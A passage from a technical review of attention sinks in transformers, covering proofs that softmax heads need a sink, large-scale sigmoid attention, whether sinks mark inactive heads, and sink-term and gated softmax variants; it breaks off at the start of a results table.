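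The toy task also suggests how sink values become so small, which Su and colleagues had listed as a gap in the no-op account. If the model already predicts well without the head, most values would only do harm, so training moves attention weight toward the token whose value does the least harm. Once many positions attend to that token, any remaining value disturbs all of them, so training shrinks it further. Guo and colleagues saw both trends in checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B. In layer 24, the weight on the sink tokens rose to between 0.9 and 1, and their values shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

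This explains how a sink grows, but it doesn't show that a sink is necessary. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, some solutions without a strong sink work equally well, because the first token's value can cancel the combined values of the other tokens. This requires the combined values to be predictable, which they are in that analysis because it assumes a fixed mix of tokens.

### The trigger task

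In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Yuval Ran-Milo studied a task with random contents, where a fixed value cannot cancel the rest. Each sequence starts with a fixed first token and contains one trigger at a random later position. Three coordinates of every vector mark whether the token is the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates, at least two, hold random numbers (zeros for the first token). At the trigger, the head must output the average of all tokens from the second up to and including the trigger:

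target at trigger position j = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1)

It must output zero at every other position. The loss, η, is the largest error at any position in any possible sequence, so a model can't get a low loss by doing well only on typical inputs.

Ran-Milo proved three theorems about this task. The first is that if a single softmax head has small enough loss, then with probability as close to one as desired, it puts nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. The second covers stacks of such layers, but guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. The third is that a single ReLU head can solve the task with zero loss and no weight on the first token.

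### Why the softmax head needs a sink

Let V be the product of the value and output matrices, so a token x with an attention weight of 0.3 adds 0.3 × Vx to the output. The proof shows that a head without a sink would need a V that maps ordinary tokens to zero, and that such a V can't produce the average at the trigger.

The argument begins with very short sequences. The first token can attend only to itself, and its target is zero, so its Vx has length at most η. When an ordinary token x comes second, the target is again zero. The first token contributes at most η and the total error is at most η, so x contributes at most 2η. The same reasoning with a third token gives a limit of 4η.

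These limits also apply to long sequences, because adding a token to the softmax denominator can only lower the weights of the others. For any ordinary token x that an ordinary position attends to, we therefore have

weight × length of Vx ≤ 4η

Each contribution has to be small separately, so the head can't put weight on several large vectors that add up to zero.

Without a sink, ordinary positions regularly put some weight on ordinary tokens. If the weight on x is 0.1 and η is 0.001, Vx can have a length of at most 0.04. Since x has a length of at least 1, V must shrink it to at most 4% of its original length.

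If this happens with some fixed probability, V must erase a range of tokens. Because the contents vary continuously, that range includes two tokens, z and z′, that differ by a definite amount in one content coordinate and are otherwise identical. In the sequence (first token, z, trigger t), the correct output at the trigger is (z + t)/2. Replacing z with z′ changes the correct output to (z′ + t)/2, a difference of half the gap between z and z′. But the first token and the erased token contribute almost nothing, so the head's output is nearly a multiple of Vt in both cases.

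That multiple can still depend on z, because z affects the weight on t. The output can therefore change, but only along the direction of Vt. With at least two content coordinates, we can always choose z and z′ whose difference doesn't lie along that direction. The head must then get at least one of the two outputs wrong by an amount that does not shrink with η, which contradicts the assumption that the loss is low.

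The proof needs an extra step for positions after the trigger. When the trigger comes second, the target is the trigger token itself, so V can't erase it. Later positions must therefore give the trigger almost no weight, at most about 4 percent if η is 0.01. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence then turns these positions into pre-trigger positions, which the argument above covers.

Every position uses the same V. Because V must preserve the contents for the trigger, the other positions must avoid attending to the contents, which leaves only the first token for them to attend to.

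### Which rules the proof covers

Ran-Milo notes that the proof works for any rule under which the weights at each position sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight. The proof therefore doesn't need the exponential. Sigmoid attention divided by its sum meets both conditions, as does linear attention with a positive kernel and a normalizer. These are also the rules besides softmax that produced many sinks in Gu and colleagues' small language models. The result would still hold for softmax weights scaled to sum to 0.1, since 0.1 is a fixed positive amount.

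Sigmoid attention without a normalizer meets the second condition but not the first, because all its weights can approach zero together. The same is true of softmax with a sink term, because the extra exponential can make up nearly all of the denominator.

The ReLU solution is simple enough to check by hand. Set the score to

score from i to k = (1 if i is the trigger, otherwise 0) × (0 if k is the first token, otherwise 1)

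and leave the values unchanged. At ordinary positions, every score is zero, so every weight and the output are exactly zero. At the trigger, every token except the first has a score of 1. If the trigger is in fourth place, dividing by 3 gives the second, third and fourth tokens a weight of one third each, which is the required average.

None of these scores is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and plain linear attention with the same division would solve the task equally well. The construction works because the weights can all be zero.

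### Small trained models

The theorems show what a good solution must look like, but not whether training finds one. Ran-Milo trained models on sequences of 16 tokens, each with 16 coordinates, until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. On 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at the eighth position, the single softmax head put a weight close to 1 on the first token at every non-trigger position, and this weight barely varied between sequences. A ReLU head with the same settings reached similar accuracy, but its weight on the first token stayed near zero.

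Ran-Milo also trained models with several layers, several heads per layer and residual connections. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads each, all four heads had strong sinks. In another with four layers of four heads each, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer put almost no weight on the first token. The ReLU versions of both models had no sinks.

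### Several layers and several heads

The theorem for deeper models is much weaker than the one for a single head. It covers stacks of single-head attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Such a stack reduces to a single weighted average of the input tokens, passed through one combined matrix. The second token's effective weight on itself is the product of its weights on itself in all the layers. If it puts at most 0.9 of its weight on the first token in every layer, the lower bound on that product is 0.1 with one layer but only 0.0001 with four. The proof excludes a solution without a sink only if the loss is far smaller than this bound. Training stopped at an error of 0.01, which is much too large, so the sinks in the four-layer model are an experimental result and not a consequence of the theorem.

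The restriction to one head per layer matters even more, because two heads can solve the task without a sink at any ordinary position. One head always averages the tokens after the first. The second does the same at ordinary positions but with negated values, so the two outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head moves its weight to the first token, whose value is zero, and only the first head's average remains. The second head therefore has a sink at the trigger, the only position after the first token where the theorem doesn't require one.

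The trained two-head models did not do this, at least in the patterns that Ran-Milo shows, so training seems to favor ordinary sinks even where they aren't necessary. This may help people who try to interpret the models, because both heads in the canceling pair appear active at ordinary positions, and someone who examined either head alone would not discover that the layer outputs zero. Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to the first token while keeping softmax could damage the off state or make the model rebuild it elsewhere, perhaps as a canceling pair.

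Full transformers can also use heads in which every token attends only to itself, which work much like a feed-forward layer. Such a head is enough if the model only needs to avoid mixing tokens, but it would fail the trigger task, which requires an output of zero. Súkeník and Lampert (2026) compare these heads with sinks in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They argue that pretrained models favor sinks because the two patterns differ in how hard they are to represent.

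It is also unclear how many real heads perform a task like this one. The apostrophe head fetches a single token instead of an average. Ran-Milo expects almost the same proof to work for that kind of retrieval, but leaves for later work a full description of which tasks require sinks.

### Averaging and summing

The comparison with ReLU is not entirely even, because the ReLU head divides by the number of tokens after the first, up to the current position. Softmax needs no such help. To see why, take two tokens with contents 2 and 4 and equal scores, and then write the same sequence twice:

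| Rule | Output for (2, 4) | Output for (2, 4, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU with scores of 1, no division | 6 | 12 |
| ReLU with scores of 1, divided by length | 3 | 3 |

Repeating a sequence doubles the softmax denominator, which halves each token's weight. There are twice as many tokens, so the output stays the same. ReLU without division gives each copy the original weight, so the output doubles. No choice of scores can therefore make such a ReLU head return the average for both sequences.

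The division does not affect the result about sinks, because zero divided by any number is still zero. It only helps compute the average at the trigger, and Ran-Milo points out that the ReLU head would not need it if the task asked for the sum.

Each rule therefore makes a different operation easy. A softmax head that attends equally to all the commas in a text, and to nothing else, averages over them, so its output is the same for 3 commas as for 30. An undivided ReLU head adds ten times as much for 30 commas as for 3, so the length of its output vector depends on the count. To judge the size of the output from a single ReLU weight, a reader also has to know how many other tokens have similar weights.

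A sink blurs this distinction. Suppose the first token has an exponentiated score of 1,000 and each comma has a score of 1 after exponentiation. Three commas then have a total weight of 3/1,003, or about 0.003, and thirty have 30/1,030, or about 0.029. The total grows almost tenfold because the sink makes up most of the denominator and keeps it nearly constant. A softmax head with a strong sink can therefore count approximately if its value vectors are long enough to compensate for the small weights.

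### Can a sink be read as "off"?

Ran-Milo cites distorted attention maps as one of the practical drawbacks of sinks. But for the apostrophe head and the code head, the sink also makes the behavior easy to find. A researcher can look for what the places where the weight moves off the first token have in common. A reader who knows the convention can tell from a weight of 0.95 on the first token that the head is nearly off at that position. ReLU attention shows the same thing more directly, with a row of zeros.

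Two papers support this reading in softmax models. *SinkRouter* (2026) found that heads that put a high weight on the opening marker add much smaller vectors to the residual stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing a head with one of the strongest sinks consistently made little difference to accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

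However, sink weight misses many inactive heads when used as a general test for them. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) ranked heads in 14 language models by 12 measures. For each measure, it zeroed the outputs of the heads judged inactive on each input and checked how many could be zeroed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 percent of the original. On average, 4.6 percent of heads could be zeroed using the weight on the first token, compared with 12.2 percent using the best of the other measures for each model. The gap was largest in the OLMo-2 models, at 1.5 percent versus 19.5 percent in the instruction-tuned version. The most reliable measure was usually the length of a head's output vector relative to those of the other heads in its layer.

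A head can be off without a first-token sink, for example if it spreads its weight over several tokens with tiny values. The threshold for a "high" sink weight also depends on the text. To flag 15 percent of the heads in the same OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a sink-weight threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. When they flagged heads by output length instead, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435.

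The opposite error, assuming that a head is off because it has a sink, may be more serious for a reader. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similarly strong sinks from multimodal models improved performance in some cases and worsened it in others. This is probably because the sink's value isn't always close to zero. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, points out that any nonzero value on a learned sink token is added to the output of every query that attends to it.

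Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separated the two cases in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also proved a limit on the value of a sink that really is a no-op. If the sink has a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value is longer than M, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εM) / (1 − ε)

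If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on the sink and the other tokens' values have length at most 10, its output can be no longer than 0.1 only if the sink's value is no longer than about 0.63. If a researcher measures a length of 5 for the sink's value, the head can't be off, even if its attention map looks like that of an inactive head.

In the image model DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero hardly changed the final representations. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Removing that vector changed the result substantially, but replacing a deeper sink's value with the sink value from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. Even these deeper sinks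 therefore seem to add mostly a constant, with little information about the particular image.

These groups come from image models, where every patch can attend to every other, so the proportions may differ in language models, but the same check is easy to apply there. An attention map shows neither the sink's value vector nor the head's output, so a reader who wants to treat a sink as an off state has to measure one of them in each head.

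## Sigmoid attention trained at scale

The sigmoid models that Gu and colleagues trained had almost no sinks, but the largest had 1 billion parameters and no special adjustments. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple tested sigmoid attention more thoroughly in work presented at ICLR 2025. They trained sigmoid models for images, speech and text, including a language model with 7 billion parameters. These models mostly matched softmax models, but only with several additions that control the size of the numbers inside the model. Some of those additions also change how a reader should interpret the attention weights.

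### Earlier elementwise attention

Researchers had already tried ReLU, squared ReLU and unmodified scores. The 2023 paper on ReLU in vision transformers compared several functions, including sigmoid, and divided each by a power of the number of tokens, but it left open why the division helped.

Ramapuram and colleagues repeated some of this work. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the division fell short unless they also used LayerScale, which multiplies a layer's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001. With LayerScale and a second addition, QK norm, almost every function they tried did about equally well, so sigmoid has no special advantage for images. In speech recognition, however, ReLU attention was unstable and less accurate. In small language models, sigmoid attention had a slightly higher training loss with the division than with the bias described next.

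### Why plain sigmoid attention starts out too large

At the start of training, most scores are close to zero. If all n scores are zero, softmax gives each token a weight of 1/n, and the head outputs the average value. Sigmoid gives each token a weight of 1/2, so the output is n/2 times as large, or 2,048 times as large with 4,096 tokens. In speech models, Ramapuram and colleagues measured sigmoid attention outputs of size 20,000 to 80,000, compared with 200 for softmax, and they traced the unstable training to these large outputs.

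Their remedy is to add a constant b, called a bias, to every score before applying the sigmoid. To match softmax when all scores are zero, each weight should be 1/n:

1 / (1 + e^−b) = 1/n, so e^−b = n − 1, so b = −log(n − 1) ≈ −log n

For 4,096 tokens, b is about −8.3. With b = −log n, the weight of a token with score s becomes

weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

If e^s is much smaller than n, this is close to e^s/n. The output is then roughly the average of e^s × value over all tokens, so it approaches a finite limit as the text gets longer. Without the bias, it would keep growing. Ramapuram and colleagues suspect that dividing by n worked in earlier models for the same reason.

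The two remedies differ when a head has to pick out one token. Dividing the sigmoid weights by n limits each weight to 1/n, or 0.00024 for 4,096 tokens. Using the bias instead gives a token with a score of 12 a weight of 0.98 and a token with a score of zero a weight of 0.00024.

The formula matches softmax except that e^s + n replaces the sum of all the exponentials. The two give similar results when the average exponential is near 1 and no token stands out. *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case, in which random tokens share a weak signal. An elementwise exponential with a cutoff then gives the same output as softmax up to a constant factor, in the limit of long texts and large vectors. The analysis uses fixed query and key matrices, so it doesn't cover heads that have learned to focus on particular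 tokens.

In general, no fixed bias makes the weights sum to one, because the bias needed depends on the scores. If all scores lie between m and M, it lies between −log(n − 1) − M and −log(n − 1) − m. In the language models, n is the maximum text length, not the number of tokens so far. If all scores are zero, the total weight is only 0.002 at the tenth token but about 1 at the 4,096th, the end of the text. Anyone who takes a small total as a sign that a head is inactive would therefore have to account for the token's position.

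The way a model represents position also affects the starting size. ALiBi subtracts more from a score the farther apart the two tokens are, so most sigmoid weights are already small. In a one-layer language model, sigmoid attention with ALiBi trained as well as softmax. RoPE rotates queries and keys according to their positions, which doesn't make the weights small, so sigmoid attention with RoPE needed the bias.

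A speech experiment illustrates why the bias should depend on length. Ramapuram and colleagues trained models on recordings that averaged 10 to 15 seconds and tested them on recordings of more than 30 seconds. In a conformer, which combines attention with convolution, the word error rate was 54.9 percent with a learned bias that started at −10, and 10.2 percent with a bias of −log n, where n varied with the length of each recording. Softmax still did better, at 7.1 percent.

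### What the universal approximation theorem leaves open

Ramapuram and colleagues proved that dropping the normalizer does not reduce expressivity in a broad sense. A transformer with sigmoid attention can approximate, as closely as desired, any function from one sequence of vectors to another that is continuous on a bounded region and permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. With enough layers, the model needs only four heads per layer, each with a single coordinate. Yun and colleagues proved the same for softmax in 2020, with two heads per layer.

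The proof first rounds every token to a point on a grid. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies both the token and the entire sequence around it, and feed-forward layers use that number to look up the right output. The softmax and sigmoid versions differ in the attention step. When scores are very large in magnitude, softmax selects the token with the highest score, while sigmoid approaches 1 for positive scores and 0 for negative ones. The softmax proof therefore builds its identifying numbers from the largest and smallest entries in the sequence, and the sigmoid proof builds them from sums of all entries above a threshold.

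This construction needs about one attention layer for each grid point. With ten steps per coordinate, two coordinates require 100 layers and twenty require 10^20, which is far too many to build. The theorem doesn't address whether training would find a good solution, how much data it would need or what mechanism the model would learn. It can't explain any difference between the two rules, because it holds for both. Ran-Milo's result is compatible with the theorem, since a large softmax transformer may be able to approximate almost anything even though a single softmax head needs a sink for the trigger task.

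Liao and colleagues give a narrower condition for fitting data. They keep the query and key matrices fixed and train only a linear readout of the attention output. The readout can't fit the data if the function applied to each score has no linear component. Sigmoid and ReLU have one, but squaring doesn't, because it maps 2 and −2 to the same value.

### How strongly the output can react to its input

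Training is easier when a small change to a layer's input causes only a moderate change in its output. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a tiny change.

If no token vector is longer than R, the bound that Ramapuram and colleagues proved for sigmoid attention grows like R². For softmax, they cite a 2023 result by Castin and colleagues that some inputs have a spectral norm of at least

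c × R² × e^(cR²)

for a positive constant c. With c = 1 for illustration, raising R from 2 to 3 raises R² from 4 to 9, but it raises the softmax expression from about 218 to 73,000. The sigmoid bound also depends on the average squared length of the vectors, not on the largest. If one vector among a thousand has length 100 and the others have length 1, the average squared length is 11 and the largest is 10,000.

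These bounds are worst cases, and Ramapuram and colleagues warn that typical values are probably much lower for both rules. When they computed exact Jacobians for a range of text lengths, the values for both rules were far below the bounds. Sigmoid attention with the bias had lower values than softmax, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between the bounds.

The constant in front of R² includes n times the steepest slope that the sigmoid reaches. For moderate scores s, the bias makes this product about e^s, so the exponential remains. The product stops growing at n/4, when the score reaches log n. For 4,096 tokens, that is a factor of 1,024 at a score of 8.3. The bound therefore favors sigmoid most clearly when something else keeps the scores small.

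### Results in language models

For the main comparison, Ramapuram and colleagues followed Llama 2's training recipe but used ALiBi for positions. The table shows average scores on nine English tests of reasoning and knowledge. The extra normalization is a layer normalization that rescales the attention output before the model adds it to the residual stream.

| Parameters | Text length | Extra normalization | Softmax | Sigmoid |
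|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | no | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | no | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

With texts of 4,096 tokens, the smaller sigmoid model was slightly unstable and fell a point behind. The extra normalization fixed this, and the larger model used it too.

Sigmoid's lead over softmax in the last two rows depends partly on ALiBi. With RoPE, which the original Llama 2 recipe uses, softmax stayed ahead in the matched runs. At 2,048 tokens, softmax scored 50.6, compared with 48.3 for sigmoid with the bias and 46.0 without it. At 4,096 tokens with the extra normalization, softmax scored 50.3 and sigmoid 49.6. The best 1-billion-parameter models at that length were almost tied, at 50.3 for softmax with RoPE and 50.2 for sigmoid with ALiBi. Ramapuram and colleagues report no error margins for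 these averages, so the results are better evidence that sigmoid matches softmax than that it outperforms it.

The 7-billion-parameter sigmoid model also trained 1.13 times as fast as the softmax model, but that comparison did not use FlashAttention, the optimized code that many softmax models rely on. Ramapuram and colleagues' optimized sigmoid code was 17 percent faster on average than FlashAttention-2 when computing attention alone, without training. In complete image models, the gain was about 8 percent when running the model and 4 percent when training it. Both rules need about the same amount of arithmetic, but sigmoid saves time because the processor does not have to track a running sum and maximum for each query.

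### Normalization returns on the output

Removing the normalizer from the attention weights worked at 7 billion parameters only in combination with a new normalization one step later:

new vector = old vector + norm(Σ weight × value)

The extra normalization has much the same effect as the bias. In the smaller model with ALiBi and 4,096 tokens, sigmoid attention with this normalization scored 50.2 with the bias and 50.0 without it.

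The extra RMSNorm step removes part of sigmoid attention's advantage in readability, because a token's contribution to the residual stream now depends on the other tokens even though its weight does not. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.88 and a value of (1, 0), and every other token has a weight near zero. RMSNorm turns the output (0.88, 0) into (1.41, 0). If a second token with the value (0, 1) also gets a weight of 0.88, the output becomes (0.88, 0.88), which RMSNorm turns into (1, 1). The first token's contribution has fallen from 1.41 to 1, although its weight has not changed.

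The same applies to interventions. Deleting one token doesn't change the other sigmoid weights, but it changes the length of the output vector, which changes the factor that rescales all the other contributions.

The extra normalization, like the RMSNorm that Li and colleagues added to each head, makes it harder for attention to produce an output near zero. A single head's output can still be small relative to the other heads in its layer if the heads are normalized together, but the layer as a whole can't bring its output near zero just by giving every token a tiny weight.

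In the speech models, the extra normalization made training smooth even though the attention outputs before it stayed abnormally large. The rest of the model receives only the rescaled outputs, so a researcher who measured the length of a head's output before normalization could badly overestimate how much the head adds to the residual stream.

### QK norm and growing scores

The other important addition, QK norm, applies layer normalization to each query and key before their dot product. If a head has 64 coordinates, RMSNorm without learned rescaling gives each query and key a length of 8. Their dot product is then at most 64, and dividing by the square root of 64 leaves a score of at most 8. With the bias for 4,096 tokens, the highest possible sigmoid weight is 0.42, though learned rescaling can raise this limit. Softmax would also give a weight of 0.42 to a token with a score of 8 if the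 other 4,095 tokens had scores of zero.

Ramapuram and colleagues trained language models with 2 to 440 million parameters at a range of learning rates. Without QK norm, both sigmoid and softmax attention were sensitive to the learning rate. Adding QK norm made both much more stable.

Speech recognition was the hardest case for sigmoid attention. A sigmoid model trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings, with QK norm, LayerScale and the bias, got 2.4 percent of words wrong on the easier test set, compared with 2.3 percent for softmax. Without QK norm, its loss and gradients spiked, though models trained on only 100 hours did not need QK norm.

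QK norm was also not a solution in an older transformer design that normalizes the residual stream after each addition. The softmax model got 6.5 percent of words wrong, while the sigmoid model with both QK norm and LayerScale got 8.4 percent wrong. The best sigmoid model used neither and got 6.9 percent wrong. Ramapuram and colleagues think QK norm and LayerScale restrict what this type of model can learn.

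Softmax has a stability problem of its own because it doesn't limit the scores. With two tokens, a score difference of 4.6 gives a weight of 0.99, and a difference of 6.9 gives 0.999. A weight of exactly one would require an infinite difference, so a head that keeps getting sharper needs ever larger scores. Scores can also all rise by the same amount without changing the weights.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) gives a reason why training pushes softmax heads in this direction. The paper analyzes a simplified head that learns one score and one value vector per token. Under softmax, a token's score rises if its value is more useful than the weighted average, and a token with a higher weight also gets larger updates to its value, so a small initial advantage reinforces itself. The paper proves that under a standard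 classification loss, starting from equal weights, all the weight ends up on one token, even though many solutions with evenly spread weights would fit equally well.

In *Better Models, Faster Training*, Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026) show that training can collapse when attention scores grow. They trained two models with 160 million parameters, identical except that one used softmax attention and the other sigmoid, on sequences of 8,192 tokens. They turned off gradient clipping, the usual safeguard that limits the size of each update. The softmax model learned normally for 40,000 steps and then collapsed. Its gradients grew from about 100 to 1.6 million, and the largest scores in its first layer rose from about 20 to 230 million. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps with gradients between 10 and 100.

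This test is deliberately harsh, with one run per normalization rule. The paper's softmax models trained smoothly with gradient clipping and shorter sequences. The settings listed for the test also don't include QK norm, so the experiment doesn't show whether softmax would have failed if its attention scores had been kept from growing too large.

Sadashivaiah and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the slope of the sigmoid, which never exceeds 1/4, but the slope of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is weight × (1 − weight), which has the same limit. They argue more convincingly that because softmax weights depend on each other, an error in one score affects the training signal for all the others. They also overlook the factor that can grow to n/4 when they describe the constant in the sigmoid Jacobian bound as independent of text length and score size.

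### Does better separation of cell types count as legibility?

In their main experiments, Sadashivaiah and colleagues at the drug company Merck used models that treat a cell as a sequence of the genes it expresses and learn to predict masked genes. Several regulators can control one gene at the same time, so the researchers expected sigmoid attention, which lets a token attend strongly to many others at once, to suit this data. They trained softmax and sigmoid models on 131.6 million cells, with up to 2,048 or 4,096 genes per cell, and tested them on six other datasets.

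The sigmoid models had a lower loss than the softmax models in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was a heart dataset with the shorter sequences, where the losses were 3.019 for sigmoid and 3.017 for softmax. Most differences were small. On brain cells, for example, the losses were 2.526 for sigmoid and 2.537 for softmax.

For the heart dataset, Sadashivaiah and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of different cell types, where an embedding is the vector with which a model represents a whole cell. The sigmoid model separated all 28 pairs of cell types better, by 25 percent on average. They report this measure only for the heart data. The sigmoid model also clustered cells of the same type more tightly on all six datasets, and it scored better on an average of three clustering measures on four of the six.

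Better separation is useful because it helps a simple classifier tell cell types apart, but it is not legibility in any of the four senses used so far. The distance between two groups of embeddings does not show which genes the model relied on, whether a head has one role, how many components the computation needs, or whether an intervention would confirm an interpretation. Two models could separate the same cell types equally well using different circuits.

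Sadashivaiah and colleagues suggest that sigmoid attention is better at learning which genes distinguish cell types, but they did not test this proposed mechanism by examining attention weights or removing genes. One could test it by setting the value vectors of the most heavily weighted genes to zero and checking whether the cell's embedding moves toward another cell type.

### Looking inside sigmoid models

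No one seems to have published a circuit study of a sigmoid language model. The closest evidence comes from attention patterns in small models trained on artificial tasks.

Varre and colleagues trained small transformers on an induction task, in which the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the sequence. A clear sink formed in the second layer under softmax, but not under sigmoid or linear attention without a normalizer. Gu and colleagues' language models showed the same difference.

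Ramapuram and colleagues studied a one-layer, single-head model that had to add up the marked numbers in a list. The input gave the numbers first, then the markers. In the version they visualized, only one number was marked. Softmax and sigmoid attention developed similar block patterns, but by the end of training the sigmoid weights were less sparse, with fewer very high values and more weight spread across the unmarked numbers. Removing the normalizer can therefore remove the sink and still leave an attention map with more entries to explain.

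That doesn't necessarily make the softmax map more faithful. If Varre and colleagues' analysis carries over to full transformers, softmax training favors concentrated weights even when the task doesn't require them. A sharp pattern would then be easy to describe but only weak evidence that just one token was relevant to the task. It remains uncertain how far the analysis applies, because their simplified head doesn't account for all tokens sharing the same value matrix in a real transformer.

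In another task, Ramapuram and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to detect whether the first two symbols of a sequence appear together again later. The sigmoid model learned this from less data, and they estimate that softmax would have needed four to five times as much. They suspect that softmax's bias toward single tokens makes it harder to find a pair, but they could not explain why eight heads per layer did not make up for this. Patching individual heads in both models could show whether they solve the task the same way. The 7-billion-parameter language models would allow the same comparison on real text, since both versions have QK norm and the extra output normalization and differ mainly in how they turn scores into weights.

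## Adding a gate or a spare term to softmax

Sigmoid attention lets a head output almost nothing, but training it at scale required a bias, QK norm and extra output normalization. Two smaller changes have a similar effect and keep softmax. One adds a sink term to the softmax denominator, and the other multiplies each head's output by a learned gate. Both are now in large released models.

### A sink term is already a gate

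Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, trace the sink term to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller, who added one to the softmax denominator so that all the weights could shrink together. In gpt-oss, a family of open models that OpenAI released in 2025, e^b replaces the one, and each head learns its own number b:

weight = e^s / (e^b + Σ e^s)

Miller's version is the case b = 0.

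This small change to the denominator amounts to a gate on the whole head. Let Z be the ordinary softmax denominator, Σ e^s. Multiplying and dividing by Z gives

e^s / (e^b + Z) = (e^s / Z) × Z / (e^b + Z)

The factor e^s / Z is the ordinary softmax weight. The other factor is a sigmoid:

Z / (e^b + Z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − log Z)) = sigmoid(log Z − b)

The quantity log Z is the log-sum-exp of the scores. It is close to the highest score when that score is far above the rest, and it equals s + log n when all n tokens have the score s. For the scores (2, 0, 0) and b = 0, log Z is 2.24 and the gate is 0.90, which reduces the softmax weights from 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 to 0.71, 0.10 and 0.10. For three scores of −5, log Z is −3.9 and the gate is only 0.02.

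*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) both derive this result. All tokens in view share the same gate, so the sink term only changes how much the head adds to the residual stream, not how the tokens rank.

An ordinary attention sink works in much the same way. If the first token gets weight a and has a value near zero, the head outputs (1 − a) times a weighted average of the other tokens' values. A weight of 0.95 on the first token acts as a gate of 0.05. Fu, Zeng and colleagues show that this gate is also a sigmoid of a log-sum-exp minus a threshold. The threshold is the first token's score, which varies with the query, whereas b in gpt-oss is the same for every query.

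A sink term that ignores the input sets a fixed threshold, but the log-sum-exp compared with it changes with every query and text. Bae and colleagues' objection that such a term gives a head little control is therefore only half right. Text length is a harder problem. If 4,096 tokens all have a score of zero, log Z is 8.3 and Miller's gate is 0.9998, so the gate leaves the head's output almost unchanged. To bring the gate down to one half, the head would have to lower every score by 8.3, which is log n for n = 4,096 tokens. In sigmoid attention, the bias supplies this shift.

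A learned b can make up part of this difference. Wang found that the average b in each layer of gpt-oss-20b ranged from 1.1 to 4.1. It was larger in layers that attend to the whole text than in those limited to a sliding window of recent tokens. This is expected, since attending over more tokens raises the log-sum-exp.

### Does the first token stop being a sink?

Wang trained models with 10 to 350 million parameters, matched except for their attention. At 350 million, the plain softmax model put 11 percent of its attention weight on the first token, whose value vectors were about a third as long as those of later tokens. In the model with a learned sink term, the sink term took 53 percent of the weight and the first token got 0.7 percent, and the first token's value vectors had ordinary length.

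The sink term improved prediction only slightly. It lowered the loss by 0.019 in the smallest models and by 0.005 at 124 million parameters. At 350 million, the average improvement was 0.010, but most of it came from one of three pairs of runs.

gpt-oss-20b is a much larger test. In its 12 sliding-window layers, Wang measured 48 percent of the weight on the sink term and 0.3 percent on the first token. In the 12 layers with full attention, the sink term took 34 percent, but six of these layers still put 9 to 17 percent on the first token. Its value vectors there were 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, so Wang concludes that these layers read the first token as content. Length alone can't establish this, as the deeper sinks in Fesser and colleagues' image models showed. Swapping in the first token's value from another text would help settle the question.

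Results from other large models are also mixed. Fu, Zeng and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial weight in DeepSeek-V4, which has a sink term. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that first-token sinks also survived in some heads with a sink term, and that the term did not consistently improve perplexity. The final model in that paper does not include it.

A sink term can even help the first token stand out. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave several models a text of one repeated token. Llama 2 lost its sink, as in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, but gpt-oss kept one. Fu, Song and colleagues attribute this to the learned sink terms, and the gate formula suggests how it could happen. If all scores are zero and b = 2, the gate is 0.12 at the first copy, which can attend only to itself, and 0.90 at the 64th. Plain softmax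 would give every copy the same output, but the sink term makes the first copy's output much smaller, so later layers can distinguish it from the rest.

### A gate computed from the current token

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, studied the other repair at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their output gate multiplies the result of attention before the output matrix:

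gated output = sigmoid(x · w) × Σ (weight × value)

Here x is the current token's vector after layer normalization, and w is a learned vector. A headwise gate is one number per head, while an elementwise gate has a separate number for each of the head's 128 coordinates. With either gate, the attention weights still sum to one.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, mostly in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token. These models had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, and trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the main results. "Largest activation" is the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

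| Gate | Average gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
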